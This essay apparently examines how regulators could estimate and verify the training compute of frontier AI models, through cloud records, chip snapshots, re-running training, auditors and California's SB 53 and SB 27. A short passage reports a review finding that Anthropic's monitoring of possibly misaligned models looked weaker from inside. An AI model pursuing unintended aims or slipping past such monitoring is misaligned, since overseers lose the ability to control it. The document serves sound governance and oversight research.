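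xAI's Grok-3 is a case where the evidence about hardware is good. xAI announced that its cluster in Memphis had 100,000 H100 chips. If all of them worked on the model for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, they performed about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. Epoch's own estimate is 4.6 × 10^26. Halving the length of the run still gives more than 1.5 × 10^26, so an outsider can be fairly confident that Grok-3 passed 10^26, provided that xAI devoted most of the cluster to it.

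The training compute of Grok 4.5, from July 2026, is harder to estimate. xAI's EU document gives a minimum of 10 trillion tokens for the text data but no maximum. With 10 trillion tokens, a model would need to use about 1.7 trillion weights per token to reach 10^26 FLOP in its main run, which would be extremely large. With 50 trillion tokens, it would need about 330 billion, which is plausible for a leading model. The document is consistent with both, and it contains nothing about the model's size, the chips or the length of the run. The size of xAI's clusters gives an upper limit on the compute, but the company also uses its chips for experiments, other models and serving customers.

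Epoch sometimes infers training compute from test scores instead, which are available for almost every model. This method assumes that developers get similar results from the same amount of compute, so a developer that has better techniques or distils a stronger model will seem to have used more than it did. This may be why the method overestimated the compute used to train Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B.

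These errors matter less for following the industry than for applying a law. If the training compute of leading models grows fivefold a year, the threefold error possible even in Epoch's confident estimates equals about eight months of growth, so a chart of many models will still show the trend clearly. But the same error leaves it unclear whether California's law applies to a closed model near its threshold.

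### What the EU asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of training content on a standard form. They must also keep technical documentation covering the architecture, number of weights, training methods, data, energy used, training time and computing resources (for example, the number of FLOP). The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation, but the public cannot.

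The public form is more useful than California's open-ended list in some respects. It applies to a named model, has fixed bands for size, and asks which AI models generated any synthetic data, which could help identify a teacher model. But the bands are very wide. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000, and every leading model will probably fall in the open-ended band above it. Developers can also give vague answers. When asked for the most relevant domain names it had crawled, xAI listed types of site, such as patent databases and community sites. It said its synthetic data came from its own models, "including Grok", without giving a version.

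The EU's disclosure rules on compute go further than those of the American states or China's filing rules. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. Developers of open-source models below that threshold are exempt from the technical documentation but must still publish the summary of training content. DeepSeek's V4-Pro could lose this exemption if post-training compute counts toward the threshold, because its main run falls just short.

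## How a disclosure about training could be checked

A notification to the European Commission is still a self-report, like the token counts in a technical report or the results in a Chinese filing. Suppose a developer states that it trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below California's threshold of 10^26. Anyone checking this has to find out three things. The first is whether the figure is accurate, because the developer may have misjudged its chips' utilisation and the run may have taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The second is whether the figure is complete, because it may be right for the main run but leave out 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The third is whether the developer has undeclared runs, such as one that used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a second model solely for internal research.

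Checking whether a reported figure is accurate requires different evidence from checking whether a developer has disclosed all its training runs. Anyone can test the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3's figures by comparing tokens with chip hours, but a developer could pass that test while training another model in secret. A satellite picture of a new data centre may hint at an undeclared run, but it cannot show that a reported figure is 30% too low.

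| Check | Accuracy | Completeness | Undeclared runs | Main cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills and usage records | Roughly | Partly | Yes, on rented chips | Low, since providers already keep them | Records exist; the state frontier laws do not require providers to report them |
| Chip sales, power use, satellite pictures | Upper limit only | No | Hints | Low | Analysts already use them |
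| Employees | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Low for the state, high for the employee | Protected in California, but narrowly |
| Re-running parts of the training | Yes | Yes, for one model's weights | No | Computing, storage and inspectors | Research |
| Weight snapshots saved by the chips | No | No | Yes, on monitored chips | New chip software and inspections | Proposal |
| Auditors with access to logs | Yes | Yes, if the logs are complete | Only on clusters they can see | Months of expert time | In use, on terms the company agrees to |

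### Cloud providers' records

Many developers rent their chips from compute providers, which therefore know how many chips each developer used and for how long. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that providers already bill by the chip-hour, which anyone can convert into operations.

A customer that rents 50,000 chips for 60 days is billed for 72 million chip hours. If each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, the chips could have performed at most 2.6 × 10^26 operations. At the usual utilisation of 30–50%, the total would be between 7.8 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26, so an official could not tell from the bill alone whether the customer had passed 10^26. But if the customer had reported only 3 × 10^25 operations, that would imply a utilisation of 12%, and the official would have good reason to ask how the rest of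 the chip time was used.

Cloud providers can probably identify large training runs and count their compute without reading the customer's code or data. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that basic technical data on how customers use the hardware should be enough to do this. Such usage data would not show what the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test, so provider records are much more useful for checking compliance with rules on compute than with rules on training data.

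Bills for computing power also help show whether a disclosure is complete. They cover reinforcement learning, synthetic data and abandoned runs, whatever the customer calls them, but they don't show how many hours went to each model. Training is harder to tell apart from serving customers than it was when the paper came out, because in reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks, which looks a lot like answering customers' requests.

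To find undeclared runs, a regulator would need reports on every customer using more than a certain amount of computing, not just those that had declared a run. Egan and Heim base their proposal on the "know your customer" rules in banking, which require banks to verify who their clients are and report suspicious ones. They suggest a threshold based on total operations, and want providers to work together so that customers cannot easily avoid it.

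The scheme is weakest for the most important companies, because several leading developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with a provider. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use as well, while Egan and Heim leave this open for further study. Covering internal use seems necessary, but a company's report on its own cluster is another self-report. A provider that has invested in its customer is not fully independent either.

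In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring some of this. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including their names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses, and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover American customers, so it would have revealed nothing about most of the developers that SB 53 regulates. Heim and colleagues recommended extending it to domestic customers who use about as much computing power as the largest models require.

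BIS had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office a year later. The duty to report training runs came from Order 14110, so it lost its basis when President Trump revoked that order. The revocation did not affect the identity checks, which came from an order Trump had signed in January 2021. A president could therefore still pursue identity checks without a new law, but would need to issue a new instruction to require reports on training runs.

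### Chip sales, electricity and satellite pictures

Outsiders can also work out how much training a developer could have done. Say a manufacturer's sales records show that a developer bought 60,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. Over six months at 40% utilisation, the chips could perform about 3.8 × 10^26 operations. If the developer declares a single run of 1.5 × 10^26, more than half of that capacity is unaccounted for.

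The gap probably has an innocent explanation, such as experiments or customer traffic, but a regulator can ask the developer to account for it and check whether the uses it reports add up to the size of the gap. The calculation is less reliable if the developer also rents chips, or has lent or sold some of its own.

Electricity use shows whether the chips are running. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, 60,000 chips would draw about 84 megawatts, which a power company would certainly notice. A long training run tends to draw steady power day and night, while the power used to serve customers rises and falls with demand, but a site that does both will show a mixture of the two patterns.

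Satellite pictures are easier to get because they need nobody's cooperation. A large data centre's cooling equipment and electrical substations are visible from above, and Epoch AI uses such pictures, along with building permits, to estimate the capacity of the largest sites. The pictures can't show which company is using the chips inside, or for what.

All of this evidence is cheap to collect and available now. It is most useful for deciding where to inspect and for making a cluster of 100,000 chips hard to hide completely.

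### Employees who speak out

A training run that uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks involves many people, any of whom could report it to the authorities. Such a report may be the best way for a regulator with no access to the cluster to learn of an undeclared run. SB 53 bans retaliation against some employees who report problems.

California's act protects whistleblowers only if they are employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. The report must concern a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people protected and weakened safeguards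 that critics had wanted.

An engineer who schedules work on a cluster might notice a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP that the company has told nobody about. The act's special protection probably would not cover the engineer, whose job has nothing to do with safety incidents. It would cover a colleague on the safety team, but keeping the run secret would not violate the act, which does not require companies to declare training runs. The colleague would have to argue that the run itself was dangerous.

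The engineer would have more protection if the company released the model without a transparency report. That would violate the act, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. A duty to declare large training runs would therefore also give the engineer much more protection for reporting a hidden run, because hiding it would be unlawful.

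Even a well-protected employee can usually give officials only a lead. An engineer may know that a training run took place but not how much of the cluster it used, so officials would still need the logs to measure that.

### Re-running parts of the training

Researchers have also looked for ways to prove what training produced a model's weights. Yonadav Shavit proposed the best-known scheme in 2023, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, partly for governments that do not trust each other. One part of the scheme checks declared training runs, and another looks for undeclared ones.

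For a declared training run, the developer keeps a transcript containing the code, the settings, the data in the order the model processed it, and snapshots of the weights at regular intervals. An inspector picks an interval at random, loads the snapshot from its start, trains on the recorded data, and compares the result with the snapshot from its end. If the two match, that part of the transcript is very probably genuine. Faking a transcript that passes is meant to take about as much work as the training itself.

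The inspector needs to re-run only a sample. If a developer divides its run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 50 of them, re-running 60 at random has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the check would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, almost twice the compute of DeepSeek-V3's main run. Dividing the run into 10,000 segments reduces the compute for the check to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but the developer must store ten times as many snapshots. A snapshot of a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so 10,000 of them would need 20,000 terabytes. The additional data needed to resume training would multiply that several times. Storing it all is expensive, but not out of proportion to a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

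If the transcript passes inspection, it shows that the disclosure is accurate, because the inspector can count the operations in each step. It also goes a long way towards showing that the disclosure is complete. The transcript must begin with random, untrained weights and end with the weights the developer uses, so the developer cannot leave out a phase of fine-tuning. But the transcript does not cover teacher models, abandoned versions or other work that did not directly change these weights.

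Reinforcement learning is harder to check. An inspector could use the model's saved attempts to repeat the changes to the weights, but this would not confirm how much computing the developer used to produce those attempts, which may be most of the total.

The same calculation can also give slightly different results on different chips, because rounding errors depend on the order of the operations. Inspectors therefore have to accept a near match, but with a tolerance tight enough that a false transcript fails.

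In 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a related method, called proof-of-training-data, to test whether a developer used the data it declared. A model briefly does better on text it has just seen, so an inspector takes some of the data that the developer claims to have used between two snapshots and checks whether the later snapshot predicts it unusually well. The developer also has to commit in advance to the random numbers that determine the order of the data, so it cannot choose a convenient order afterwards.

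This takes much less compute than repeating the training. Running a model on a piece of text takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so testing 1% of the tokens on two snapshots would take roughly 0.7% of the compute used in the original run. The method is good at detecting large false claims about the data but may miss a small quantity of undeclared material. Such an omission matters little for counting compute but more for safety, because a small collection of dangerous data can be important.

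To find undeclared runs, Shavit would have the chips' built-in software occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match each snapshot to a declared run. If an undeclared run used 5,000 of a company's 100,000 chips, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Governments would also have to track chips after they are sold, so that nobody could build up a large stock that inspectors never visit.

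Neither part is ready for a regulator to use. Choi and colleagues tested their methods on models far smaller than today's largest. The snapshot system would require chip makers to change their products and a government to set up an inspectorate. No American or Chinese law described so far requires developers to keep such transcripts. A regulator could start by requiring them to do so, because developers already save snapshots during long runs and an inspector cannot re-create deleted ones.

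### Auditors with access to the logs

An auditor can avoid many of these technical methods by reading the company's own records. With a cluster's complete scheduling logs, an auditor could recalculate a reported total, add the computation used for post-training, and look for large jobs that match no declared model. The auditor could check whether the logs were complete by comparing them with electricity bills or a cloud provider's invoices.

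The most extensive example so far is the work done at Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, test results, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

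METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Nobody could have concluded that with much confidence from public documents, because Anthropic does not publish its training compute. METR's access also shows that a company can let outsiders see such data without ruining its business.

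This study took about 28 person-weeks of skilled work. Confirming one compute total should take far less, but a regulator would need people who could read the logs for every developer above the threshold.

The study also showed a weakness of voluntary access. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Whatever the reason, an auditor with a legal right to the records could have continued. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies. Signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors, who may face similar pressure. An embedded evaluator assigned by the state, as AB 1 proposes, would face less.

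### What the public version left out

Several of METR's reviews allow a direct comparison between public and confidential disclosure. Anthropic publishes regular assessments of the dangers its models pose. It released a redacted version of its August 2026 assessment, *Risk Report* (2026), and showed METR a fuller version.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, was unlikely as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal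 a higher risk if there were one.

The fuller version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and did not inspect its systems. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions at its request. The public therefore learned that the monitoring looked worse from inside, but not what the examples were.

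The public and fuller versions of Anthropic's report also differed on how much AI had sped up research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said the speed-up was significant but less than twofold. The fuller version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher, although the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. "About two" would have told readers more than the public statement did, though that statement was not false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low but said they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

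Outside reviewers can also catch plain mistakes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report, from February, had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low but considered the report's evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed about the risk if it had seen only the report.

In these cases confidential access produced a better check than publication alone, but everyone else has to trust the reviewer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore cannot check whether METR read that evidence correctly.

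Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on this kind of private judgement. She argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too young for ordinary auditing, because companies do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods of measurement. Publishing the evidence would let other researchers debate it and develop such standards.

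This argument is strong for risk assessments but weaker for training compute. An auditor could disprove a statement that a model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP under an agreed counting rule. Two competent auditors with the same logs should get nearly the same answer, so the public loses less by letting one of them check it in private. A sensible division would be to publish as much of the evidence about risk as possible and allow more secrecy for the records behind a compute total. In both cases, the auditor's conclusion and the existence of any redactions should be public.

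Anthropic moved some way in this direction in October 2026, when it began to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can demand redactions only in categories set in advance, and METR may say whether it considers the redactions justified.

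One of those categories is model architecture, which would presumably include the number of weights a model uses per token. METR might therefore be able to confirm a compute total without being able to publish one of the two figures needed to calculate it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists compute and training information among the information the company considers too commercially sensitive to share publicly.

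### Keeping the records secret

Companies have good reason to protect these records. A rival could learn a company's methods from the data, code and settings in a full training transcript, and the transcript's last snapshot is the finished model. A compute total reveals much less, because nobody could reproduce the training from it.

Evaluators who hold such information become targets too. METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own. In March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a large amount of credit. In May someone probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

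The simplest protection is to collect less. A regulator applying a threshold could ask whether any model passed 10^26 FLOP during the past quarter, and have an auditor confirm the answer from logs that never leave the company. Illinois's engrossed bill allows something similar for its annual audits. An inspector could repeat part of a training run on a sealed cluster at the developer's site that would report only whether the snapshots matched. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", in which hardware keeps data hidden even from the company operating the hardware, will eventually let cloud customers prove facts about their work without revealing the rest.

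A developer can also let a regulator check later whether its records have changed, without revealing their contents when it makes them. It runs each log and snapshot through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code, and sends the code to the regulator the same day. Nobody can work out the contents from the code, but even a slight change to the file would produce a different code. If an inspector asks for the file a year later, they can hash it again and compare the two codes. This costs almost nothing and uses standard software. It does not prove that the original record was true, so someone still has to compare a sample with the bills or re-run a segment of the training.

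A regulator could combine the developers' answers and publish totals, such as the chip hours used for all declared runs. Because there are so few developers, it would have to choose its categories carefully to avoid revealing any one developer's answers.

Narrow questions have a drawback too, because they can miss important information. METR's reviewers changed their view of Anthropic's monitoring because of examples in the fuller report, which they might never have seen if they had been allowed only yes-or-no answers. An inspector who could ask only whether a run passed 10^26 FLOP would not notice that the developer had begun using most of its chips for reinforcement learning. A regulator could keep its routine questions narrow but have the right to see the underlying logs when an answer does not match the bills, the power use or an employee's account.

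## Whether reported compute can trigger or limit AI development

How closely a regulator needs to check a compute figure depends on how the regulator plans to use it. A regulator can use the figure as a filter to choose which models to examine, or as a trigger that requires developers above a threshold to test their models or file a report. It can also limit the computing itself. A trigger requires more accurate and timely information than a filter, and a limit requires more still.

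| Use | What the figure decides | Error it can tolerate | When the regulator needs it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Which models officials examine | A factor of about three | Within a few months | Epoch AI's public estimates |
| Trigger | Which developers have legal duties | Small near the threshold | Before the duty applies | California's SB 53 |
| Limit | Whether work may continue | A few per cent | While the work is under way | None in force; California's SB 27 is a proposal |

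Even if outside estimates of training compute are off by a factor of three, an official could find every model above 10^26 FLOP by examining all those with estimates above 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Some of these models would turn out to be below 10^26, and testing them would waste some time but do little other harm.

The same error would be unacceptable in a trigger. A developer that had actually used 5 × 10^25 FLOP could face duties that lawmakers never intended for it, and a court would be very unlikely to uphold a fine based on such a rough estimate. A trigger needs a figure from the developer's own records and an agreed counting rule.

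The timing of reports matters most for a limit. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and running at 40% utilisation, performs about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. A training run on that cluster that had reached 9.5 × 10^25 operations would pass a limit of 10^26 within two days. With monthly reports, the state would learn of the breach only after it had happened.

SB 53 doesn't give California enough information even for a filter, because developers never report the figure that decides whether the law covers them.

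### Why regulators chose compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for using training compute to decide which models deserve attention. Their main argument is that compute indicates how capable a model is. Models trained with more compute make fewer errors in predicting text they have not seen, and they usually have broader abilities. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it, and more people are likely to rely on it.

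Compute is also practical to measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, but not test results or the number of users. The calculation takes little effort, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's methods. A developer that uses less compute to stay below the threshold will normally produce a weaker model, which partly achieves the law's purpose. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

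Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should be an initial filter. They would use it to trigger notification, risk assessment, testing and even some precautions, provided the regulator can drop those precautions if they prove unnecessary. They would not normally base the final choice of safeguards on compute alone. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues reach a similar position and add that any threshold needs a mechanism for updating it.

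### What training compute misses

Much of this case rests on how developers built models in 2024. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, partly because post-training usually used about 1% as much compute as that run, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. The reinforcement learning behind Reflection's Beam may have used as much compute as its main run, so that reason may no longer hold for every model.

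Post-training can change a model's abilities a great deal even when it uses little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can help as much as multiplying training compute by five to twenty. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that spans California's threshold.

Training compute also excludes the computing a model does when it is used, which can affect the problems it solves. A model that uses 50 billion weights per token needs about 10^11 operations to generate one token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 10^14. If the same model works on a hard problem for 10 million tokens, it takes about 10^18 operations and may find a solution that it would have missed in a short answer.

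Distillation also makes training compute an unreliable measure of a model's abilities, because a student model can acquire abilities that took far more compute to create than its own training used.

Some models are also dangerous because of what they specialise in. For this reason, the 2023 federal order set its threshold for biological models at 10^23 operations. Nvidia's A100 chip dates from 2020, and a thousand of them could perform that many operations in about nine days at 40% utilisation. A general threshold low enough to catch such a model would also catch a huge number of harmless ones.

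These objections are much stronger against a rule that treats every model below the threshold as safe than against a filter. Heim and Koessler accept that some small models are dangerous and some large ones are not, and want other rules for the small ones.

### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less compute. If this efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a run of 10^25 FLOP matches an older run of 10^26 after *t* years, where:

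g^t = 10, so t = 1 / log₁₀ g

With a tripling each year, *t* is about 2.1 years. The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10^25 FLOP buys what 10^26 did |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years |
| 5 times | 1.4 years |
| 10 times | 1 year |
| 100 times | 6 months |

The threshold of 10^26 FLOP dates from October 2023. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer in December 2026 would need only about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP to match what 10^26 FLOP could achieve in 2023. Beam's main training run used slightly more than that, about a thirtieth of California's threshold.

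Efficiency may now be improving faster than a tripling. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a newly trained model below 10^25 FLOP can probably already beat larger models that are several months old. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published their assessment, *Analyzing SB 27*. If the older model used 10^26 FLOP and is six months old, that is a tenfold gain in half a year, the fastest rate in the table. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro, whose main run used less than 10^25 FLOP, is three to six months behind the leading models on reasoning tests, which supports their view.

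Neither comparison isolates the effect of better algorithms, because both may include gains from distillation and post-training, but a regulator cares about the total gain. Reasoning tests also cover only part of what a model can do. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before without faster growth in training compute, which suggests that the rate of gain has risen. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would have given legislators more time to adjust.

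### Lower thresholds, combined tests and thresholds on developers

Lowering the threshold every year could offset gains in efficiency. To keep pace with a yearly tripling, a threshold of 10^26 in 2026 would have to fall to 3.3 × 10^25 in 2027 and 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028. It would then cover many more models, according to Epoch AI's count.

Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise a threshold. Experience may show that models of a certain size pose little risk, and society may get better at dealing with attacks and failures. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also catches smaller organisations that are less able to afford compliance. Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on the law's purpose, which could be to cover a fixed level of ability or only the most advanced models at any time. SB 53 does not settle this. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier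 Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the law's annual review as a response to "scope creep", in which growing compute brings more developers under the law. That concern is a reason to raise the threshold, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Any change also has to pass the legislature, which could take longer than the faster rates in the table allow.

Combining compute with another measure can make up for some of compute's weaknesses, depending on whether a model must meet both conditions or only one. SB 1047 as passed required a model to exceed a compute threshold *and* a cost threshold, which made the law narrower. Its first version covered a model that used more than 10^26 operations *or* could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much in 2024. This would have kept up with better algorithms automatically. But a developer cannot be sure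 before training how well its model will perform, so such a test would conflict with the aim, stated on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, that new definitions allow earlier and simpler decisions.

Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, or with the number of users to find the most widely used ones. A 2024 draft law by Chinese scholars similarly listed compute, the number of weights and scale of use among its criteria.

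Legislators can also apply the threshold to the developer rather than to each model. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research is worth watching even if it spreads the work over ten small models, and its total spending includes teacher models, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Disputes would then be about accounting, as they would under AB 1's spending test. A small laboratory with a dangerous biological model would still fall below the threshold, so legislators would need a separate, much lower one for specialised models.

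### What SB 27 would add

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026, and the legislature has not yet considered it. SB 53 uses compute only to decide which companies it covers, while SB 27 would also require companies to report how they use their computing power and to limit how much of it goes to research.

According to Lifland and colleagues, the main duties would apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development, including chips and pay, in the past 12 months. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) reports that Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest but did not name them.

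| Provision | Main terms | What the state must know to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly public reports | Model capabilities, staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work, and compute allocations | Whether the company's records support its figures |
| Cap on research, from 1 April 2027 | A maximum share of compute for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents; percentage still blank | What all the company's chips are doing |
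| Waiting period, from 1 April 2027 | A delay before a new model can do or help with frontier research; length still blank | When the weights last changed, and how staff use each model |
| Further state powers, from July 2027 | Other limits on the pace of progress, or a minimum share of compute for safety | Depends on the limit |
| Independent verification, from 1 October 2028 | Outside checks of the monthly reports | Full access to the underlying records |

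California's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before using its powers.

SB 53 uses compute to guess how dangerous a model is, while SB 27's cap treats compute as a research input that the state can ration. The cap is therefore less open to the objection that compute is a poor measure of danger, but errors in measuring compute matter much more.

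During the waiting period, a company could train and evaluate the model, serve it to customers, and use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve its architectures or training processes. The period would run from the last change to the model's weights. If it lasted six months, a model finished on 1 May could be used for these restricted purposes from 1 November. If the company fine-tuned the model on 1 August, the new version could not be used for them until 1 February.

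The state would need to know when a model's weights last changed, but no current American law requires companies to report this. A company could easily prove the date by sending the state a hash of the weights on the day it finished training. Showing that nobody has used the model for research since then is much harder. An engineer is allowed to ask a model to fix a bug in a customer product but may break the law by asking it to fix the training code.

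### How the measuring method can change the result

Under SB 27, companies would count operations, but Lifland and colleagues say each company could choose how to measure them. A company can be above or below the cap depending on the method it chooses.

A hypothetical company has 100,000 chips and faces a cap of 20%. It uses 30,000 older chips for research, each with a 16-bit peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, and runs them at 40% of that speed. The other 70,000 chips are newer and serve customers. Each has a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. These chips average 20% of their 16-bit peak because they often wait for requests or data.

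| Measuring method | Research | Everything else | Research share | Under a 20% cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip hours | 30,000 chips | 70,000 chips | 30% | No |
| Operations performed | 1.2 × 10^19 per second | 3.5 × 10^19 per second | 26% | No |
| Peak operations, all in 16-bit | 3 × 10^19 per second | 1.75 × 10^20 per second | 15% | Yes |
| Peak operations, with customers' chips in 8-bit | 3 × 10^19 per second | 3.5 × 10^20 per second | 8% | Yes |

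The company does the same work in every row and could defend each method. Counting chip hours overstates the research share because the older chips are slower. Counting peak operations understates it because the chips that serve customers are idle more often. The last method halves the share again only by using a different number format. A company with a single type of chip would have fewer ways to lower its figure, so the rule is unfair as well as easy to manipulate.

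Deciding what counts as research matters just as much. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a made-up compute allocation report in which 64% of compute goes to research on capabilities, 19% to customers, 4% to safeguards, and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle. Whether idle compute counts toward the total can also affect compliance. A company that used 14.5% of all its compute for research would be just under a 15% cap, but if 7% was idle and left out of the total, research would take 15.6% and exceed the cap.

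Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a better basis for these reports in the longer version of the proposal, published on its website under the same title. Each company would log the chip hours, chip type and purpose of every job. The state could publish a fixed rating for each type of chip, and every company would multiply its hours by those ratings. In the example, ratings of 1 and 2.5 would give a research share of 15%, whatever number format the company used. Companies could not choose their own ratings, although no single rating captures everything a chip can do.

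Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to enforce a slowdown, because companies would have a strong reason to cheat. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even under a slowdown. If this means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for research might be using 21%. That would be accurate enough to catch a company that ignored the cap, but not one that exceeded it slightly.

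### Enforcement before October 2028

The cap would start 18 months before independent verification. Until then, the state would have to rely on companies' self-reports, which Lifland and colleagues note the regulator itself would have no power to audit. This is the bill's clearest practical flaw, because a limit needs better evidence than a filter or a trigger, and the state would have almost none of its own while companies were learning how the rule worked.

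The delay exists because few people know how to audit a large cluster, and nobody has settled how to classify jobs that serve both research and customers. But the state could require companies to keep complete logs from the first day and let auditors examine the earlier months once audits begin. A company that expected a later audit would have less reason to lie in the meantime.

The penalties could then have some effect. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation per day, or a percentage of worldwide revenue that the bill leaves blank, whichever is greater. A breach lasting from April 2027 until October 2028 could cost about $549 million even at $1 million per day. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, with no daily multiplier.

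Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every attempt to slow AI research, including rules that never mention compute, will need verified allocation reports. For example, a company could get around a waiting period by running the new model on chips that nobody monitors. The argument seems right for any rule about what happens inside a company, and it is a good reason to establish verified reporting before imposing limits.

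### Would the bill slow AI research?

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) favour using both the cap and the waiting period, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period does more once AI systems carry out much of the research themselves. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. Lifland and colleagues call it quite optimistic to expect SB 27 to cause a delay of about a year.

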